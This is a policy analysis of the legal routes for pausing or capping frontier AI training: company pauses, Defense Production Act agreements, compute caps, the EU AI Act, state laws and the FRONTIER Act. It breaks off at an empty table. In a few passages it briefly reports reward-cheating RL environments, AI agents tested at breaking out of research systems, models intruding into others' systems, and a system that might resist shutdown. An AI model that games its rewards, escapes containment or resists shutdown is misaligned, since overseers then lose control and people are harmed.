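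OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training over security concerns lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said in the announcement that no safety or security incident prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

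The companies could stop quickly because they needed nobody's approval. Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. The companies also found faults during the pauses. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the RL environments it was using for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating. In September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

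But these pauses were narrow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that neither company was stopping. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects even during the November delay, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

Outsiders also rely on the companies to disclose pauses. According to Axios, Anthropic's position in mid-August was that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Outside checks on the repairs are also limited. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They said in October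 that they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It removed that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later it delayed pretraining anyway, even though Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pledge was therefore a poor predictor of what the company would do. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under its own Preparedness Framework, which it can also rewrite.

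Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). This gap is the best evidence of what a law would add. UNN attributes it to competition and investors' demands, which is plausible. Amodei thinks only a law can secure wide compliance.

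But he does not want a general halt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A sharper critic, thezvi, thinks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race while its safety standards remain far too low, which would make a six-week delay much too small to matter.

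### When companies agree to stop together

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A joint pause would remove much of that cost, and the idea has support at the top of the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

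An actual agreement among AI companies to pause development would be legally dangerous. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A joint pause would delay products that customers want. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

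Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. A pause on AI training would have a better purpose, but it would also be an agreement among rivals to develop a technology more slowly.

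Without special antitrust protection, companies may jointly ask Congress for a law, and each may pause for its own reasons. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular plan, though a favourable reply does not prevent a private lawsuit. A public offer to stop if everyone else does is riskier, because the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. Anthropic says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, and section 708 of the DPA could make such a mechanism lawful.

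Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence to antitrust suits over actions they take to carry it out. LawAI's list of possible uses includes agreements to pause training runs or to set how fast they increase in size.

Trump began to use it for munitions in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he delegated the power to the defense secretary because of fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks. An AI agreement would have to follow the same procedure:

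1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. For munitions, the bottlenecks served this purpose. For AI, a president could point to models that have broken into other organisations' systems.
2. The president delegates the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, probably the commerce secretary in the case of AI.
3. That official gets the attorney general's approval to consult the companies. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the FTC.
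4. A government official chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, under published rules, and someone keeps a full transcript. The meetings are normally open to interested people, but the government can close sensitive ones.
5. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
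6. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

The June memo opened this process for munitions but did not create an agreement. Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said he had been working on one since around the previous September. The Federal Emergency Management Agency completed the process in 2020 for an agreement on pandemic medical supplies, which took effect in August after a public meeting in May. An AI pause would probably also take months to arrange, so companies that wanted to stop immediately would have to do so separately.

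A pause would also have a different aim from both precedents, which were meant to get more goods made and delivered. But Section 708 requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general's finding would be harder to get, because a critic could argue that shared security standards would achieve the same purpose with less damage to competition. A halt to large RL runs until each company's containment passed an agreed test would be much easier to justify than a year without training.

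To use the defence, a company must show that its actions fell within the agreement, and it loses the protection if it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Section 708 covers federal and state antitrust laws but not European competition law, which could matter to companies with large European businesses. Joining the agreement is voluntary, and members can leave.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because established developers could set a pace that suited their own plans and made it harder for newcomers to catch up. A section 708 agreement gives the government more control than a blanket exemption would, since officials chair the talks and antitrust agencies monitor the results. How much this control helps depends on whether the officials want a strict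 agreement.

The procedure also cannot start without the president. Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, and WLRN reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Section 708 does not expire, so a later president could use it without a vote in Congress.

### When the government orders a stop

A president who wanted to make an unwilling American company stop AI development would need authority from an existing law. Three laws come up most often, and each has a different weakness.

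The power to allocate materials, services and facilities under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the best candidate for capping training compute without a new statute, because it covers domestic companies. The Commerce Department's regulations define one type of allocation order, an allotment, as the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility for a specific use. A government lawyer could describe a cap as an allotment of computing services for each training run. Another type, a directive, can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item.

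But Title I is meant for shortages. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in another way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. A president who wanted less training because the models were dangerous could not honestly make the second finding. Chips may well be scarce, but a cap would leave some idle without giving any to the armed forces. The government could try to avoid the test by calling computing power a service, but the Commerce Department's regulations also reserve allocation for shortages and severe disruptions to supply.

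The precedents fit the narrow reading. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War. LawAI wrote that nobody had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it during the pandemic. In at least one clear case, FEMA restricted exports of masks and gloves in April 2020 to keep them for American users, which again moved scarce goods to people who needed them.

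In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use Title I against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein, writing about that dispute, points out that a threat can work even if the order would fail in court. A president could use the same uncertainty about whether an order would hold up to pressure a company into a "voluntary" pause. But a company that resisted could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days.

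The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a foreign manufacturer no longer has an interest in a chip once an American company has bought it outright. A president might instead allow imports of new chips only if the buyer promises to limit training. The legal argument for this is stronger because IEEPA expressly mentions importation. But the restriction would not cover chips already in the United States or made there, and a president would struggle to describe a Californian company's research plans as a threat from abroad.

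**Section 606(c) of the Communications Act** lets the president, after proclaiming a national emergency, close radio stations and certain devices inside the United States. The devices must emit electromagnetic radiation and be suitable for use as a navigational aid at a distance of more than five miles. Computer chips emit some radiation at the frequencies the section covers, but a rack of servers does not meet the navigational requirement. Congress added that requirement in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might find American cities by following radio signals.

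The same section also lets the president suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for devices that emit radiation, including computers. Those rules exist to limit radio interference. If a president amended them to regulate the AI industry by banning large training runs, courts would almost certainly block the ban under the major questions doctrine. A neighbouring provision, section 606(d), lets the president close wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war. Such an order might cut a data centre off from the internet, but a model could still train on data already stored there.

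### Limits through electricity and permits

States and local governments can use their ordinary authority over land, pollution and electricity to slow the growth of computing power. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A state doesn't have to find that AI is dangerous to order such a pause, because deciding when a large new customer may connect is part of running a grid.

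A pause on approvals affects training indirectly, because it delays new data centres but leaves the connected ones running. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in under five months without any new connection. Developers can also move to another state or generate their own power. xAI used gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, which made air pollution permits part of the dispute.

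Grid officials also cannot easily tell training from other work, because a data centre may use electricity to run a hospital's software in the morning and to train a model overnight. A state could put a condition about training in a connection agreement, but a company could then argue that a utility regulator had no authority over AI safety. Local resistance is nevertheless growing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the midterm elections. These limits could slow the growth of the whole industry, but they are a poor way to stop one dangerous training run.

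### Two bills that would create the power

Congress could give the government a direct power to stop AI systems or their development. Two bills would do this in very different ways.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat |
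| What companies must do | Maintain a technical means of shutting their systems down | Not release superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development |
| What triggers a stop | Certain catastrophic incidents | The statute itself |
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary | Congress, when it passes the bill |
| When the stop ends | When the shutdown order does | For the pause, when a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks |

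The AI Kill Switch Act mainly provides a power to respond after an incident. As Crowell & Moring describe it, the secretary could order a shutdown when an AI system causes one of the listed incidents, by which time much of the harm might have happened. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary act against an imminent risk. A shutdown order works only while the developer controls the model. If a company has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, switching off the company's servers leaves the other copies running.

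Still, the duty to build the switch would have some value before any disaster. Under its monitoring system, OpenAI already instructs staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A statute could require every large developer to maintain a similar safeguard and would prevent a company from removing it to save money.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start its pause without waiting for an official to act, so a reluctant president could not prevent it by doing nothing. For people who distrust the administration, that is an advantage over the Kill Switch Act, though a president could still decline to enforce the pause. If an agency with a director but no staff counted as "established", the condition for ending the pause might be met before anyone could judge whether training was safe.

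The bill's biggest difficulty is defining superintelligence. WLRN quotes a September summary that describes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or dominate humans. Crowell & Moring lists more concrete criteria, including a system's ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

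Some existing models may already meet some of those criteria. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, UNN reports. OpenAI says Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the bill might ban models already on sale. If a system must meet all of them, a developer could make a lot of progress before the ban applied. Congress would have to settle this in the bill's text, because companies would challenge any ambiguity in court.

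A developer could also claim that a pause took its property and that the government owed it compensation. In the closest precedent, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Developers would have some basis for distinguishing the case, because idle chips lose value faster than land, but a temporary pause for safety would probably survive a takings claim.

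Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Lieu plans to push his again in the next one. Crowell & Moring cites news reports that Representative Ro Khanna also plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards exist.

### A cap of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose Congress chose a number instead and forbade any company to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It puts xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Frontier models now use roughly 10^27, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

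The cap would therefore forbid a repeat of GPT-4's training run, which used more than one and a half times the permitted compute. Training Grok 4 took 50 times the limit, and training a frontier model today takes about 100 times the limit. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described above would reach the limit in about three days.

A compute threshold is far less drastic when it triggers reporting or testing than when it caps training. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a law that covers models above 10^25 FLOP. He argues that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size would presumably take on all of a frontier developer's duties. His complaint would be more serious under a cap. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, published in 2024. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP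 counted all the computation behind a model, any further training of that version would be illegal. If it counted only new computation, a developer could stay under the cap by dividing a large run into several smaller ones.

A fixed cap also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI researchers and their colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, if an older model used more computation than the cap allows, developers could match its performance within the cap after about 8 × log₂(the model's training compute ÷ the cap) months.

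| Model | Training compute | Multiple of the cap | Months until its performance fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 45 |
| A frontier model in late 2026 | 10^27 | 100 | 53 |

The months are counted from when each model was trained. By this estimate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 years ago without exceeding the cap, and could match Grok 4 in 2029. The full range of five to 14 months gives about two to six and a half years for Grok 4.

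These figures could understate how well the cap would work. Researchers discover some improvements by running large experiments, which the cap would prevent, and some methods save more computation on large models than on small ones. But the cap would give developers a much stronger incentive to find savings. They could train small models on the outputs of existing larger ones, or use more computation for each answer after training, which a cap on training alone would not limit.

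If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, the government would have to lower the cap from 10^25 operations to about 1.3 × 10^24 after two years and 1.6 × 10^23 after four to keep that performance out of reach. Congress could vote on each reduction, but every vote would give developers another chance to block it. Congress could instead write a schedule into the original law, though a schedule based on today's estimate might turn out far too strict or too loose. Letting an agency lower the cap when it has evidence that algorithms have improved would be more flexible.

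The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that call for extra safety duties, and the European Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Developers may still train models above the threshold, so a mistake in setting it does less harm than a mistake in setting a cap would.

An American agency would need explicit authority from Congress to lower the cap, with a standard for using that authority, such as the level of model performance the cap is meant to prevent. If the statute contained only a number, developers would have a very strong case against any lower one, and the cap would permit more capable models every year without a vote to allow them.

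## What agencies can do once a statute has passed

Congress can set a purpose and a standard in one statute and delegate later technical decisions to an agency, so that those decisions don't each need a new vote. Chip controls already work this way. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has since rewritten its limits on AI chips several times without another vote.

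A step that needs a vote this year may need only an agency's decision once a suitable statute has passed, though the hard part is choosing which decisions to delegate. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it upheld a broad delegation 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The major questions doctrine is also less of a threat, because the statute can provide the clear authorisation that courts look for.

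### The EU AI Act

The European Union has delegated more of these decisions than any American legislature. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and national ministers approved it in the Council two months later. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

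The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with few staff a clear cutoff. He also warns that it might miss models whose abilities come from reasoning methods rather than a larger pretraining run. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly address this by also counting computation used in later training, but they don't count the computation a finished model uses to answer a question.

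The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless legislators object:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act.
2. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.
3. Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population.
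4. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

Either body can also revoke the Commission's power altogether. The delegation lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

Congress could not copy this check exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house alone cannot veto an executive decision. Under the Congressional Review Act, both houses can cancel a new agency rule by simple majority, but the president can veto their resolution and usually would if his own administration wrote the rule. Congress therefore has more reason to put firm limits in the original statute.

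The Act states its duties broadly, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail on how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with input from about a thousand participants and published it in July 2025, and the Commission endorsed it three weeks later. Neither Parliament nor any national legislature voted on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it is complying.

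Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

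A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could therefore face a fine of €600 million. American officials have to negotiate for the kind of access the Commission can demand, and they have no general power to order a recall.

So far, the Commission has mostly used its softer powers, such as issuing guidelines and endorsing the code. It does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold or fined a developer under these provisions. A fine within four months would have been surprisingly fast, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. Officials can demand information without announcing it, so it is harder to tell how often they have. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act is good evidence that one vote can create strong powers over frontier models, but it is too early to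 say how well the Commission will use them.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. Both place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours; register with the state |
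| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | The attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Vote | Large majorities in both houses, September 2025 | 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, June 2025 |

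New York's legislators passed a stronger bill than the state ended up with. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

SB 53 grew out of an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Advocacy groups lobbied for both laws, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but neither law had a ballot measure or large protest movement behind it. That suggests legislatures can pass duties to publish and report without much public pressure. It is weaker evidence that they would pass a power to block models, which both governors rejected or removed.

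Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first big federal proposal appeared in June 2026. Republican-led Utah came close to adding a fourth with HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed".

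SB 53 also shows that a legislature can choose to delegate very little. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature has to vote on them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would delegate more than the state laws do. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They later split it so that its parts could go to different committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with four colleagues on July 23.

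The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with its own duties and those of any tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
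| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

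A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the minimum requirements for safety plans and license the verification organisations. These organisations would make the bill's most difficult judgement, which is whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Congress would thus delegate to an official, who would rely on private companies that the developers hire. The under secretary would have to set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence.

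The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
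2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one that lasts 90 days, and can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

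Courts generally could not review the order until it became final, although a developer could bring constitutional claims at any time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by training the model slightly further.

This emergency power would fill the largest gap in existing authority, but the bill would also take some power away. The emergency order would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer try to stretch the DPA to cover such a case. Officials might still use export controls, as Commerce did with Mythos and Fable, if they could justify them on other grounds, such as foreign espionage. Anthropic or another developer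 could then argue that the real reason was imminent catastrophic risk, which Congress had reserved for emergency orders.

The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the pieces of the original draft might be recombined for a floor vote in December. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. The current bill will lapse in early January, so her version matters more to anyone planning beyond this Congress.

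### Thresholds, staff and expiry dates

Even a statute that looks strong can leave an agency unable to keep up with advances in AI. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, the under secretary must consider improvements in algorithms when reviewing the compute threshold but may only raise it, even if those improvements let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
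|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, in either direction, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 | The under secretary, upwards only |

At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimated, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 1.3 × 10^25. The new model would be as capable as one the bill covers today, but its developer would owe no federal duties unless it had also trained a larger model. The sponsors reasonably want officials to be able to exempt smaller companies, since cheaper computing will bring them above a fixed threshold. The bill could allow this and also let the under secretary lower the threshold when a smaller model proves dangerous. Europe's power to designate individual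 models is another, more precise solution.

The money thresholds leave a second gap, because a company enters the large tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on training but used its models only internally could have almost no revenue, and would then not need a safety plan or audit. The under secretary could not fix this, because the bill lets that official raise the revenue threshold but not lower it.

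An agency also needs enough staff. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, with public comment on each, less time than Biden's officials took to propose a single rule on reporting. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no funding for the new office, though another bill could provide it. Without enough staff, the office would probably license verifiers late, and the largest developers could not hire a licensed verifier until it did.

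Shortages could weaken an emergency order. If a developer waited 10 days to request a hearing and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The European Commission may face similar limits. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, some of whom worked on research and industrial policy instead of enforcement. That is a small team to check companies that spend billions of dollars a year on training.

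Expiry dates are a more deliberate weakness. Under the June draft, both the federal duties and the freeze on state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would have forced Congress to review a law that might already be out of date. But Congress could also have let the duties lapse by accident, as it did with the DPA in 2025. If only the threshold expired, and the agency could set a new threshold, this would prompt the same review with much less risk.

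### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws. Congress can write it into a statute, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which prevents them from being stricter. The choice matters for AI safety because states have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not.

Congress has rejected a broad ceiling before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass preemption that year also failed. The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

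- In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

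None of these preempts a state law by itself. The president cannot simply eliminate state laws, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, points out. The FTC's policy statement would only explain how the agency interprets the law. An agency can preempt state laws with a binding rule, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject.

Pressure from Washington may have had some effect anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it. The White House letter to Utah is a clearer example of federal officials influencing a state without legal power over it.

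Supporters of preemption have a serious argument about cost, though it is weaker for frontier safety laws, which put their main duties on a handful of rich developers and already resemble one another. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that states may define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would suffer most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

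Critics of the June draft came from both parties. More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the draft's three-year freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

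The FRONTIER Act addresses part of Bullock's objection. It bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection law. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

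But the narrower clause has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said of the three-year freeze that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". By his reasoning, a permanent ban on the same kinds of state law would be worse. The word "new" is also ambiguous. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a state could argue that a duty it imposed before Congress acted is not new.

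The ban on state duties is also broader than the federal duties. For example, the federal duty to report incidents would apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, while the ban would cover reports about any "AI model". If a developer's largest model had used 9 × 10^25 operations and thieves stole its weights, neither the federal government nor California could use these laws to require a report. The ban would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have up to a year after that to publish their safety plans. Congress could avoid both gaps by displacing a state duty only for developers that already have to meet a federal one.

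On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so that it would override only state laws that protect people less. This would remove most of the risk that a weak federal rule displaces a strong state one, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they want. Her office had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear how anyone would compare a state law with the federal one. For example, a state might require incident reports sooner but impose smaller fines. If courts had to decide which law was more protective as a whole, developers could delay enforcement for years. Comparing one duty at a time would be easier, so that the state's deadline and the federal fine could both apply.

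## International agreements and the Senate

American law has little effect on a developer that trains its models in China on Chinese chips. To limit what that developer does, the United States would need an agreement with the Chinese government. Most of the binding agreements that the United States makes never go to the Senate for a treaty vote, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. People on both sides of the debate often mistakenly assume that a binding agreement has to be a treaty.

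In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between states, but in American law the word usually means only an agreement made with the Senate's consent under Article II of the Constitution. The United States' other binding agreements with foreign governments are called executive agreements, and they are equally binding under international law. From 1939 to 1989, the United States made 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a State Department count in The ALI Adviser, a blog of the American Law Institute.

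### Four forms of agreement

An executive agreement must rest on some legal authority, which can be a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. No existing treaty looks like a plausible basis for limits on AI. The remaining options are an executive agreement based on a statute, one based on the president's own powers, an Article II treaty and a nonbinding commitment. The table draws mainly on *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress.

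| Form | Vote needed | Effect in US courts | Notice to Congress | How the US leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
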